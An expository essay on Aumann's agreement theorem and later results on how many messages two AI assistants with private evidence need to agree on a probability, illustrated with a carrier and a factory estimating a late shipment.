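# Agreement between separately trained AI systems through limited communication, and what it does for cooperation

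## What it means for two AI systems to agree

The theory of agreement concerns two parties with different evidence about the same question who try to reach one estimate by exchanging messages. Economists and mathematicians began developing it in the 1970s, with people in mind. The same problem comes up between AI systems that two companies have bought from different developers.

Suppose a factory is waiting for a carrier to deliver a shipment of parts. Each company runs an AI assistant, and the two assistants must agree on the probability that the shipment will arrive late, which the companies will use to decide whether to hire a backup truck. The carrier's assistant can read the ship's position and maintenance log, while the factory's assistant can read the customs file and the supplier's packing records. Neither company will share its records with the other. The carrier's assistant puts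 the probability at 0.2 and the factory's assistant puts it at 0.5. They may exchange only a few short messages, each containing a probability.

Each assistant starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it sees the evidence in a case. For example, its prior covers how often ships on this route run late and how much a missing customs form matters. Its *posterior* is the probabilities it assigns after taking that evidence into account. The 0.2 and the 0.5 are posteriors. If both assistants have the same prior, and know that they share it, they have a *common prior*. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 can then come only from the different records.

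To describe what evidence rules out, theorists list every way the world could be, in as much detail as the question needs, and call each one a state. States that a party cannot distinguish, given its evidence, go into the same cell, and the cells together make up that party's *knowledge partition*. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) gives the example of a stranger who is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One party learns the stranger's sex and the other learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, the party who knows the sex is certain that the stranger is a woman, while the party who knows only the age assigns that a probability of 50%.

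*Common knowledge* is something that both parties know, that each knows the other knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry describes a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. When one of them says so aloud, the others learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that everyone else knows, and knows that everyone else knows that too.

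A *round* is one message from one party, to which the other may respond. Two estimates rarely match exactly, so much of the later work requires only *ε-agreement*, in which the two reported estimates differ by at most a chosen margin ε, such as 0.05. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson also allows a failure rate δ, the share of cases in which the estimates may differ by more than ε. He shows that the parties can reach this kind of agreement within a number of messages that depends only on ε and δ, however much evidence they hold.

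### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. The theorem assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule, which here means setting the probability of states their evidence excludes to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one.

The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses averages. It builds a set of states for two parties, Alice and Bob, starting with the true state and repeatedly adding every state that either of them could not tell from one already in the set, until the set stops growing. The final set represents everything that is common knowledge between them about the true state, and it consists of whole cells of Alice's partition and also of whole cells of Bob's. If Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it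 must be the same in every one of her cells inside the set. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average of those equal posteriors, so it equals Alice's posterior. By the same reasoning, it also equals Bob's.

It is a strong assumption that two parties start with common knowledge of their posteriors. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis restate their 1982 result that the parties can reach it through conversation. Two parties with a common prior over finitely many states take turns announcing their current posteriors, and each updates on what the other announces. Eventually both stop changing their minds, and at that point they agree. Aaronson explains that as long as their estimates differ, an announcement by one of them must split some cell of the listener's partition. Split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states allows only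 finitely many splits.

### Nine states and four messages

Liang illustrates the process with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice can tell from her evidence whether the true state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and Bob can tell from his whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. The event is {3,4}, which we can take to be the shipment arriving late. The true state is 1. In Liang's version, both announce their probabilities of the event at the same time. If they instead take turns, starting with Alice, they announce 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3.

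| Round | Speaker | Message | What the speaker would report, by state | States ruled out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1–6; 0 in states 7–9 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Bob | 1/2 | 1/2 in states 1–4; 0 in states 5–6 | 5, 6 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Alice | 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1–3; 1 in state 4 | 4 | 1–3 |
| 4 | Bob | 1/3 | 1/3 in states 1–3 | none | 1–3 |

Alice sees that the state is 1, 2 or 3. The shipment is late in one of those three, so she reports 1/3. She would also have reported 1/3 if she had seen {4,5,6}, where the shipment is late only in state 4, and 0 if she had seen {7,8,9}. Her report therefore publicly rules out only 7, 8 and 9. Bob sees that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The shipment is late in two of those four, so he reports 1/2. If he had seen {5,6,7,8}, he would have reported 0, so his report also rules out 5 and 6.

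So far, neither party has learned anything about the shipment. Bob could tell from the start that Alice would report 1/3, because both of her cells that overlap his give that figure, and Alice could tell that Bob would report 1/2. Each therefore knew that their estimates differed, but this does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because the estimates were not yet common knowledge.

Bob learns from Alice's second 1/3 that the state is not 4. If it had been 4, she would have started from {4,5,6} and ruled out 5 and 6 from Bob's 1/2. She would then have been certain of a late arrival and reported 1. Bob is left with {1,2,3}, so he moves to 1/3, and his message rules out nothing further.

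Bob ends at Alice's estimate, rather than halfway between the two at 5/12, because he uses her number to infer what she must have seen. Two systems that each move some distance toward the other's estimate may well converge, but they do so by a different process, and the theorem does not support the number they reach.

A transcript of such an exchange can be hard for an outsider to interpret. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two ideal reasoners can repeat the same two different estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They also construct an exchange in which the first four messages are all 1/4 and the next two are both 3/4. Any finite series of estimates could open a rational exchange, except that if one party reports 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. ε-agreement, which requires only that reports match at one moment, is therefore weaker than the settled agreement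 of the theorem.

### Why systems trained apart may lack a common prior

Changing Bob's prior in the nine-state example shows that agreement depends on the common prior. Suppose that Bob's prior makes state 3 twice as likely as any other single state, that Alice's prior is still even, and that each knows the other's prior. Alice reports 1/3, Bob now reports 3/5, Alice repeats 1/3, and Bob ends at 1/2. The messages have ruled out the same states as before, and both parties commonly know that the state is 1, 2 or 3. They have no evidence left to share, so they will stay at 1/3 and 1/2. If Alice had wrongly believed that Bob's prior was even, she could not have interpreted his report of 3/5, because none of his cells could have produced it under that prior.

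A trained system's prior comes from its training data, its learning procedure and any later adjustments by the developer. Two developers make these choices separately. Their data may overlap heavily, but that isn't enough to give the systems the same prior, and a common prior also requires each system to know that the other has it. Aaronson points out that people with a common prior would also agree on the probability of each reading of an ambiguous sentence. If the factory's assistant counts a shipment as late after the promised hour and the carrier's assistant only after the promised day, 0.5 and 0.2 are estimates of different events.

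One defence of the common prior, which Aaronson takes from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, is that two people's priors were the same before whatever made them differ, such as their friends or kindergarten teachers. Everything since then counts as evidence. The argument is about people, but one could try applying it to AI systems by treating the training data as evidence. Two systems with the same architecture and learning procedure would then have had the same prior before training began. But developers may well use different architectures and procedures, training need not follow Bayes' rule, and the list of states would have to include every body of data that either developer might have used.

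More generally, to work out what a message rules out, a listener must know what the speaker would have reported in every other state, which means knowing the speaker's partition. Liang notes that this is a weaker assumption than it looks, because the list of states can be enlarged to cover uncertainty about the partition itself. But the two parties then need a common prior over each other's possible evidence as well as over the shipment. Wei Dai, in the LessWrong post *probability space aumann agreement*, doubts that people can keep up such chains of inference, since one error invalidates the whole chain, and thinks it much easier for them to tell each other what they know. The factory and the carrier cannot do that because their records are confidential.

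Agreement does not require a common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example with four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in which Alice's prior puts all its weight on *a* and *b*, and Bob's puts all its weight on *c* and *d*. Bob also has probabilities for the case in which he is wrong and the state is *a* or *b*, and there he splits the weight evenly, as Alice does. When the true state is *a*, they are commonly certain that each assigns probability 1/2 to *a*. They agree because their probabilities match on the part of the state space that contains the true state. Separately trained AI systems could match in this way, but separate training does not guarantee it.

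### Agreement, accuracy and joint action

Whether two systems agree on an estimate, whether it is accurate, and whether it lets them act together are separate questions.

Agreement alone is easy to reach. Aaronson observes that two parties who ignored their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree before sending a message. A shared but mistaken prior similarly brings the parties to the same wrong number. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes Aumann's theorem as a result about parties with a "common and correct prior". Of these two conditions, equal posteriors require only that the prior be common, while its correctness matters when someone compares the estimates with what happens.

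One test of accuracy is *calibration*, which means that among all the events to which a system gives probability p, a fraction p should happen. If 20% of shipments on a route are late, an assistant that reports 0.2 every time is calibrated but of little use in telling one shipment from another. A more demanding standard is *information aggregation*, which requires the parties to reach the estimate they would hold if they pooled all their evidence. Alice and Bob do this in the nine-state exchange, because their cells together leave exactly the states {1,2,3} possible.

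Two systems can also agree on an estimate and still miss the answer their combined information would give. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) describes two firms, each either profitable or losing money, and each aware only of its own result. They want to know whether both are in the same condition. If all four combinations are equally likely, each firm's posterior probability that they are is 1/2 whatever its own result, and this is common knowledge before either firm speaks. Announcing 1/2 therefore gives the other firm no new information, and the exchange ends there. The shared estimate is calibrated but as uninformative as an estimate can be, although the firms could settle the question by each stating its own result.

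Suppose the two assistants agree on a 0.3 probability that the shipment will be late. A late shipment would cost the factory $50,000 in lost production and the carrier a $2,000 penalty, and the backup truck costs $6,000. Without the truck, the factory expects to lose $15,000, so it wants the truck. The carrier expects to lose only $600, so it will not pay for one. They agree about the probability but still have to bargain over who pays for the truck. If the factory is willing to pay, the truck is worth hiring at any probability above 0.12. Both of the original estimates, 0.2 and 0.5, are above 0.12, so the assistants could have recommended the truck without agreeing on a probability.

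Two players with the same interests may fail to coordinate on the better action even when both know which it is. Liang presents the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game, in which two players do best by choosing the same action, but only one of them observes which action is better. When the riskier action is better, her computer emails the other player, and their computers send confirmations back and forth until an email gets lost. If the informed player plays safe whenever safe is better, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe every time, however many confirmations arrive. They do so even when both know that the riskier action would be better and each knows that the other knows.

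*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that agents with partial information work together better when they send calibrated probabilities than when they send an *action message*, which names only the preferred choice. In its maze task, pretrained language models that wrote out their probabilities often did no better than models that named an action.

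## Proofs that a few messages can be enough

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two parties with a common prior will eventually agree, but their bound on the length of the exchange grows with the number of states, which can be enormous. If the carrier's file and the factory's file each contain 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are up to 2^20,000 states. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) restates a later theorem by Nielsen that also covers continuous quantities, but that theorem describes only where the estimates end up in the limit and does not bound the number of rounds.

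Aaronson proved that if two Bayesian parties with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, the estimates will be within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) messages, except with probability δ. This bound does not depend on the number of states. The result contradicted his initial conjecture that honest people might disagree because reaching agreement would take absurdly long.

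The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian reasoner cannot predict the direction in which another with the same prior will disagree with her. Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas in an ordinary conversation she might hope for a move to 10% or 15%. His estimate may be 85% or 95%, depending on what he knows, but she cannot predict whether it will be above or below 90%. An estimate that keeps moving unpredictably in steps of about ε is a random walk, and a random walk between 0 and 1 reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. To make this exact, Aaronson tracks the average square of the estimates. As long as the parties differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises that average by more than δε²,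 and it can never exceed 1.

Agreement takes few bits here because the parties only have to match each other. Computing an arbitrary function of their two files to within 0.1 of its true value would take a number of bits that grows in proportion to the size of the files.

The δ in this theorem is a probability under the shared prior. If that prior is wrong, the true state could be one that both parties consider extremely unlikely, and the ceiling may not hold there. Aaronson therefore describes his result as showing that both parties expect to agree when they start the conversation.

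An exact probability can take many digits to write down, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. Both parties track the estimate of an imagined onlooker who shares their prior and hears every message but has seen neither file. A party sends "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above the onlooker's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The bound on the number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), but with a constant factor of 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound rises from 1,000 messages with exact probabilities to about three million two-bit messages.

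For some questions, exchanging exact announcements can take nearly as many messages as the upper bound allows. Aaronson constructs a case in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of coin flips and estimate a quantity that depends on products of neighbouring flips from the two lists. Alice's first announcement lets Bob work out her first flip. That closes the gap between their estimates, but Bob can now combine her flip with his own, which opens a new gap of the same size. This continues for nearly 1/ε² messages. A different procedure needs only two messages. Each party sends the start of its list, replacing more and more of the flips with random ones further down, so that no single term leaves a large gap at the end. With δ = 0.1, about 24 flips from each party are enough. Aaronson could not show that any question requires more than about log(1/ε) bits under every possible procedure, so he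 left open how much a better procedure could reduce communication in general.

### The cost of computing the messages

These counts ignore the work of producing each message. To determine what a message rules out, a Bayesian has to average over every state that remains possible, which is impossible in practice with 2^20,000 states. Aaronson asks whether parties with limited computing power could imitate the ideal exchange so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows both files and reads the transcript, could barely tell the difference.

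He assumes that each party can compute the quantity for any given state and can draw random samples from the states that either party would have considered possible before the conversation. Each party then builds a tree of samples. The first level holds states that it considers possible, the next holds states that the other party would consider possible in each of those, and so on, with one level for each message to come. The parties also add a little random noise to their messages. Without it, a party whose estimate was very close to a threshold would have to compute that estimate almost exactly to know which message to send. The noise at most doubles the upper limit on the number of messages.

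The amount of computation does not depend on the size of the files, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for ε = δ = 1/2, which only requires the estimates to be within 0.5 of each other half the time, Aaronson's procedure uses more than 2^36,864 samples and evaluations. That number has over 11,000 digits, so no real system could run the procedure as it stands. Aaronson expected later work to reduce the number, and he notes that it is so large partly because he never assumed that the parties could sample states consistent with the messages so far.

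### Conversation calibration

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth drop the common prior and do not require either party to compute a posterior. Two parties face a long series of cases. In each case, they see different evidence and take turns reporting a number until they reach ε-agreement. Both then learn the outcome before the next case begins. The paper's example is a doctor working with a diagnostic model, but the setup fits a carrier and a factory that handle many shipments together just as well.

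The parties must satisfy a condition called *conversation calibration*. Suppose the carrier's assistant reports a 0.2 chance of lateness for 200 shipments, and 40 arrive late. Those reports are calibrated. But just before them, the factory's assistant had said 0.5 for 100 of the shipments, of which 35 were late, and 0.1 for the other 100, of which 5 were late. The carrier's assistant was ignoring useful messages. To be conversation-calibrated, it would have to report 0.35 for the first group and 0.05 for the second.

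Formally, take a round k in which Alice speaks, a value v for her report, and a value v′ for Bob's report in the round before. Let S be the set of cases that reach round k with these two reports, and let yₜ be the outcome of case t, which is 1 for a late shipment and 0 for a punctual one. Alice is conversation-calibrated if, for every k, v and v′,

Σ (v − yₜ) = 0, summed over all cases t in S.

In other words, the outcomes average v across the cases where Bob has said v′ and Alice then says v. Bob must meet the same condition when he speaks. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* uses "cross-calibration" for the general property that one party's probabilities stay correct when cases are sorted by another's forecast.

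This is much less than Bayes' rule requires. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation so far, while conversation calibration requires this only given the last two reports. To make the mathematics work with finite data, Collina and colleagues also group the other party's reports into bands, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and allow a small error.

### Deriving the bound

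The proof measures accuracy by squared error, the square of the difference between a report and the outcome. Thirty-five shipments are late among the 100 for which the factory's assistant reports 0.5 and the carrier's assistant, now conversation-calibrated, answers 0.35. The report of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in every case. The report of 0.35 has a squared error of 0.4225 in the 35 late cases and 0.1225 in the other 65, which averages 0.2275. The improvement is 0.0225, which is the square of the gap between 0.5 and 0.35.

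This holds for any pair of reports. Because v is the average outcome in S,

average of (v′ − yₜ)² = average of (v − yₜ)² + (v′ − v)².

Expanding the left side also produces a term proportional to the sum of (v − yₜ), but conversation calibration makes that sum zero. So each time a calibrated party answers, squared error falls by the squared gap between the two reports.

Once a case has ended in agreement, the final report stands and its error no longer changes. Suppose that after some round the parties still differ by more than ε in at least a share δ of all cases. In those cases, the latest report has cut squared error by more than ε², which lowers the average over all cases by more than ε²δ. Average squared error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. After that, the parties have reached ε-agreement in all but a share δ of cases.

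This is the same upper bound that Aaronson found, but δ is now a share of the cases that actually occurred rather than a probability under a prior.

The argument also shows that, apart from small calibration errors, the final reports are on average at least as accurate as either party's first reports, and that longer conversations bring larger gains. It does not show how the final reports compare with the estimate the parties would reach by pooling their evidence. For that comparison, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) relies on a stronger condition, conversation swap regret, which implies conversation calibration.

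With ε = δ = 0.1, ε²δ is 0.001, so the ceiling is 1,000 rounds. A seven-bit message can distinguish 128 levels of probability, which is enough for a tolerance of 0.1. The whole exchange therefore takes at most about 7,000 bits, which is less than a page of text.

A thousand turns is a lot, but it is an extreme worst case. The first party would have to be certain and wrong in every case, and each later round would have to leave a gap of barely more than 0.1 in barely a tenth of the cases. Calibration alone rules out most of those rounds, because a calibrated report of p has an average squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Each such round removes about 0.001 of that error, so only about 250 more can follow the second party's first answer. Larger disagreements reduce the error faster. If the reports differed by 0.3 in every case, each round would remove 0.09, and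 at most two such rounds would be possible. How long conversations usually last is an empirical question.

### Naming an action instead of a probability

Often the parties only need to agree on what to do. In the second version of the theorem, they exchange action messages, and both judge actions by the same utility function, scaled from 0 to 1. They are in ε-agreement when each considers the other's action at most ε worse than its own.

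In the factory's decision about the $6,000 backup truck, a utility of 0 stands for a loss of $50,000 and 1 for no loss. Hiring the truck then has a utility of 0.88, and going without it has a utility of 1 minus the probability of a late arrival. With ε = 0.1, the parties tolerate a difference of $5,000. Both assistants' first estimates favour the truck, so they agree after one message each. The theorem assumes a single utility function, so it does not cover the carrier's own interest.

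The calibration condition now applies to the named actions. Across all cases where Bob has named one action and Alice then names another, the forecasts behind her choice must be right on average. If she thinks her action is more than ε better than his across those cases, it really is better by that much on average, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. As long as disagreement persists in a share δ of cases, each round therefore raises average utility by at least εδ. Utility cannot exceed 1, so this can continue for at most about 1/(εδ) rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100 rounds, or 100 bits if there are only two actions.

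The ceiling is lower than the 1,000 rounds for probabilities because a gap of ε now counts as ε rather than ε². But the two ceilings are for different kinds of agreement, since ε was a difference in probability there and is a difference in utility here. Parties who agree on the truck may still be far apart on the chance of delay.

Naming actions also helps when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose the assistants must estimate the chances of d outcomes, such as arrival on each of the next five days. If they exchange all d probabilities and must match on each, the total squared error can start as high as d, and the ceiling rises to d/(ε²δ). If they name actions, the ceiling does not depend on d, though the number of past cases they need for calibration still does.

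| What each message contains | What the parties need | Ceiling on rounds | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact probability | Common prior, Bayes' rule | 1/(δε²) | 1,000 |
| High, medium or low | Common prior, Bayes' rule | 3,072/(δε²) | 3,072,000 |
| A probability | Conversation calibration | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Probabilities for five outcomes | Conversation calibration for each outcome | 5/(ε²δ) | 5,000 |
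| An action | Calibration given both parties' actions | about 1/(εδ) | about 100 |

For more than two parties, Collina and colleagues make one of them a hub. The hub must be calibrated against each of the others separately, while the others need only be calibrated against the hub. Once everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, any two parties are within ε of each other. In their analysis, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parties. Requiring the hub to be calibrated for every combination of the others' reports would be far more demanding, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Parties with a common prior don't need a hub. Aaronson shows that N such parties who can each talk only to their neighbours in a network need on the order of ND²/(δε²) messages, where D is the number of links between the two parties that are furthest apart.

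### Making any model a calibrated participant

A developer can enforce the condition on any existing model by wrapping it in Converse, an algorithm from Collina and colleagues. The wrapper's first message in each case is the model's own prediction. For later rounds, the wrapper keeps a small predictor for each combination of a round and a range of the other party's reports. If the factory's assistant reports 0.47 in round 2, the carrier's wrapper sends the number given by its predictor for "round 3, after a report between 0.4 and 0.5". When the outcome arrives, the wrapper updates every predictor it used.

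Each predictor works from its own record of past cases. In each new case, it picks two neighbouring values, such as 0.34 and 0.35, and reports either one. Once the outcome is known, it records the case under whichever of the two was closer to the outcome, even if it reported the other. For each value, it tracks whether that value was too high or too low on balance for the cases recorded under it. It always picks a pair whose lower value has not been too high and whose higher value has not been too low. This rule works even against an adversary who picks the outcomes to defeat it. After T reports, changing the predictor's numbers by at most 2√T + 1 in total would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 reports, that is an average change of at most about 0.02.

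This wrapper uses the underlying model only for the first message. The ship's maintenance log affects the carrier's first number, 0.2, but the carrier's next number depends only on how past shipments turned out after similar messages from the factory. The guarantee still holds, because that next number is at least as accurate on average as the factory's message just before it, up to the calibration error. But the wrapper poorly represents two systems reasoning about each other's evidence. The same theorem would also cover a participant that kept using its own evidence in later rounds, as long as it stayed calibrated.

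### Outcomes in place of a prior

In Aaronson's theorem, each party uses the common prior to work out what the other's message implies. In the prior-free theorem, each party learns this from experience. The carrier's assistant needs a record of how often shipments were late after the factory's assistant said 0.5. It does not need to know why the factory's assistant said 0.5, or what it would have said in some other state. Both parties must therefore go through a long series of cases and see how each one turns out.

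The wrapper's guarantee takes effect only after a very long run. The number of cases that Collina and colleagues require grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which for ε = δ = 0.1 is a billion before any constant factors. With the constants in the paper's closing corollary, the formula gives no finite ceiling until the parties have seen more than 200 billion cases. Naming actions requires far fewer cases. With two actions and two outcomes, the figure is about 2.6 million, again before constant factors, which would take about seven years at a port that handles 1,000 shipments a day. These figures allow for an adversary, and ordinary shipments should be easier to learn from. A party may also be well calibrated before the run begins, but nobody can check this without observing a good number of outcomes.

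The guarantee is also an average over the run. The parties may fail in up to a share δ of cases, and these could all be of one kind, such as every shipment in the typhoon season. A case picked at random from the run will end in agreement within the ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ, but this bound does not apply to a case picked because it is unusual.

The prior-free theorem gives no guarantee for a question that comes up only once. Suppose the assistants must estimate the chance that a particular canal will close next year. They have no record of what the factory's 0.5 has meant on such questions, and the outcome will arrive too late to help. Collina and colleagues prove a theorem for single conversations, but only for Bayesians who share a correct prior. They first show that such a Bayesian is conversation-calibrated however the other party behaves. They then imagine a long series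 of cases drawn from the prior, starting with the real one. Most conversations in the series must be short, and each is equally likely to be short, so the first probably is too. With ε = δ = 0.1, it ends within 3,000 rounds with a probability of at least 0.9, or within 151 rounds if the parties name actions.

For one-off questions, then, the parties again need a common prior. If they start with different priors, they can try to build a common one through conversation. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) takes this approach, then applies Aaronson's method with the resulting prior.

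### Whether language models have anything to agree about

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models because it is about beliefs and they have none, which is a more basic problem than lacking a common prior. A belief assigns a probability to a proposition about the world, while a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned a probability of 0.7 to rain. If someone rephrases the question, the model may contradict itself, which a Bayesian would not do. On this view, when a model changes its answer during a debate, it is producing new text from a longer prompt rather than revising a belief.

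The parties in Aumann's theorem differ because they have observed different things. Konigsberg argues that AI models given the same prompt differ for other reasons. Two copies of one model have the same information, and their answers differ only through random sampling. Two different models differ because their developers built them differently. Konigsberg calls both cases pseudo-disagreement and concludes that one model's answer gives another model, or a human observer, reason to update beliefs about that model, but not about the world.

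Conversation calibration doesn't seem to require the parties to have beliefs, because its definition mentions only reports and outcomes. The derivation doesn't depend on why a party reports 0.35, so squared error would fall by the same amount whether that party was a Bayesian, a language model or a lookup table. Konigsberg compares a model's internal representations of truth to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. A thermometer's reading is still good evidence about the temperature, and readings from two rooms can provide more information about a house than a reading from one.

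The reply succeeds against the argument from belief, at least where there is a record of outcomes. It also undermines the claim that a model's answer carries no information about the world. If shipments are late half the time when the factory's assistant reports 0.5 and a tenth of the time when it reports 0.1, its reports are evidence about shipments, whatever produced them. This could be true even of two models with the same prompt, if one was trained on shipping records that the other was not. Konigsberg replies to a similar objection that differences between trained models are information about the models. That is true, but if a model's reports rise and fall with the rate of late arrivals, the reports are also information about arrivals. The two assistants also differ more from Konigsberg's examples than two models with the same prompt do, because each has a file that the other cannot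 read.

Other parts of the objection still hold. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have no separate evidence to combine, so their agreement does little more than reduce sampling noise. Rephrasing is also a problem, because a record of what a model's 0.5 has meant under one wording may not carry over to another wording or to the next version of the model. And the reply does not apply to one-off questions. The theorem for single conversations requires each report to be a real posterior from a correct prior, and Konigsberg denies that language models have such posteriors.

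Konigsberg allows in the abstract that systems with "calibrated Bayesian uncertainty estimates" may need separate treatment. A language model inside the Converse wrapper would give calibrated reports without being Bayesian, but the calibration would come from the wrapper and its records. Experiments are needed to test whether language models can meet the condition with the probabilities they write themselves.

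## Proofs about the cost of different priors

In the altered nine-state example, Alice's prior makes all states equally likely, Bob's makes state 3 twice as likely as any other, and each knows the other's prior. Their messages rule out every state except 1, 2 and 3, and the exchange stops with Alice's probability at 1/3 and Bob's at 1/2.

Ruling out a state does not change the odds among the states that remain. Alice began with odds of 1:1:1 among states 1, 2 and 3, Bob began with 1:1:2, and they still have those odds at the end. A message could change these odds only if it were more likely in one of the three states than in another. But neither party's evidence distinguishes between these states, so each would send the same messages in all three. Alice could have predicted Bob's final probability of 1/2, so learning it gives her no reason to change her own.

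Even opening the files would add nothing. Alice might move toward Bob's view if she thought he favoured state 3 because of something he had seen, such as years of shipments on this route, but that experience would be evidence, not part of his prior.

### How far apart two priors are

In *Almost Common Priors* (2013), the game theorist Ziv Hellman introduced a measure called *prior distance*. For two parties with one prior each, it is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign. Alice assigns 1/9 to each of the nine states, while Bob assigns 1/5 to state 3 and 1/10 to each of the others. They differ by 4/45 on state 3 and by 1/90 on each of the other eight, so the prior distance is 8/45, or about 0.18. The distance ranges from 0, when the priors are identical, to 2, when no state has positive probability under both.

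Two parties' probabilities for any event can differ by at most half the distance between their distributions. After the messages, the relevant distance is the one over the states that remain possible. Alice assigns these states probabilities of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, while Bob assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The distance is 1/3, so their estimates can differ by at most 1/6, which is the gap between their probabilities for the third state, 1/3 and 1/2.

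Two parties can therefore reach ε-agreement without identical priors if they pool their evidence and their priors are within 2ε of each other over the remaining states. Starting with similar priors does not guarantee this, because the distance between them can grow when evidence rules out states. In the example, it rises from 0.18 to 0.33 because the remaining states happen to be those on which Alice and Bob differ most.

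Hellman expresses the limit in terms of bets. Suppose that Bob wins $70 from Alice if the shipment is late and pays her $50 if it is not. If Bob thinks the probability of a late shipment is 1/2 and Alice thinks it is 1/3, each expects to gain $10. With a common prior, it could not be common knowledge that both expect to gain from such a bet. Hellman proved that with different priors, it cannot be common knowledge that each party expects to gain more than the prior distance times the largest sum that could change hands. In this example, that limit is a third of $70, or about $23.

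### A procedure for building a common prior

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), since revised as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, analyzes how many messages agents need to reach agreement without a common prior. In its framework, N agents (people or AI systems) work on M tasks. Each task has up to D states and a function that gives each state a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a late shipment and 0 for an on-time one. The agents know each other's knowledge partitions, but each has its own prior. Agreement means that, for every task, their expected values are within ε of each other, except with probability δ.

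The agents first announce their estimates and rule out states, as Alice and Bob did. After each round, they check whether any single prior could have produced all of their current posteriors. Once they find one, they adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method for parties who have a common prior.

Such a prior can exist even if no agent started with it. Suppose there are four states. Alice can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and Bob can tell {1}, {2,3} and {4} apart. Alice's prior is uniform, and Bob's gives state 3 three times the weight of each other state. A prior that produces Alice's posteriors must make states 1 and 2 equally likely, and also states 3 and 4. A prior that produces Bob's must make state 3 three times as likely as state 2. The prior (1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 3/8) does both, so Alice and Bob have the same posteriors as if they had both started from it, and Aumann's theorem applies to them.

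To bound the length of the first stage, Nayebi assumes that continued disagreement always leads some agent to rule out a state. This splits a cell of that agent's partition, and no agent can have more than D cells, so N agents can make only about ND splits. Passing the estimates around a group takes on the order of N messages, which gives N²D in total. Adding Aaronson's stage and allowing for M tasks gives an upper bound of order

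MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

For two agents and one task, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constant factors. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a shipment, D is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so the total is about 1.06 million messages, which would take about 12 days at one message per second. Ten more features would raise the total to over a billion. The second term is larger than the 1,000 messages in Aaronson's theorem for two parties because it contains δ² rather than δ, but the difference is small compared with D.

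A million messages is far more than two parties need to agree about 20 yes-or-no features. Each party could send its whole file in at most 20 bits, so after 40 bits both would know everything that either of them knew. The first term counts how often an exchange of estimates could rule something out, which can be far more often than the amount of evidence requires. If the parties don't know each other's priors, there is a better reason to expect the amount of communication to grow with D, because a prior over D states consists of D − 1 independent numbers.

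### Disagreement that produces no new information

The altered example contradicts the assumption behind the first stage. Alice and Bob disagree after their fourth message, and no later message can rule out any more states. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* states the assumption as a lemma and explains that agents who disagree must eventually receive a "surprising" message. That is true if they have a common prior, but with different priors, an agent can know exactly which number the other will send and still disagree with it.

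The exchange can stall even when the parties' combined evidence would settle the question. Suppose Lehrer and Samet's two firms, each of which knows only whether it is itself profitable, now have different priors. The first firm considers all four combinations equally likely. The second assigns 0.35 to both being profitable, 0.35 to both losing money, and 0.15 to each mixed case. Whatever its own result, the first firm reports a 1/2 chance that they are in the same condition, and the second reports 0.7. The reports therefore reveal nothing about either firm's result, and the gap of 0.2 never closes. If each firm instead stated its result, which takes one bit, both would know the answer.

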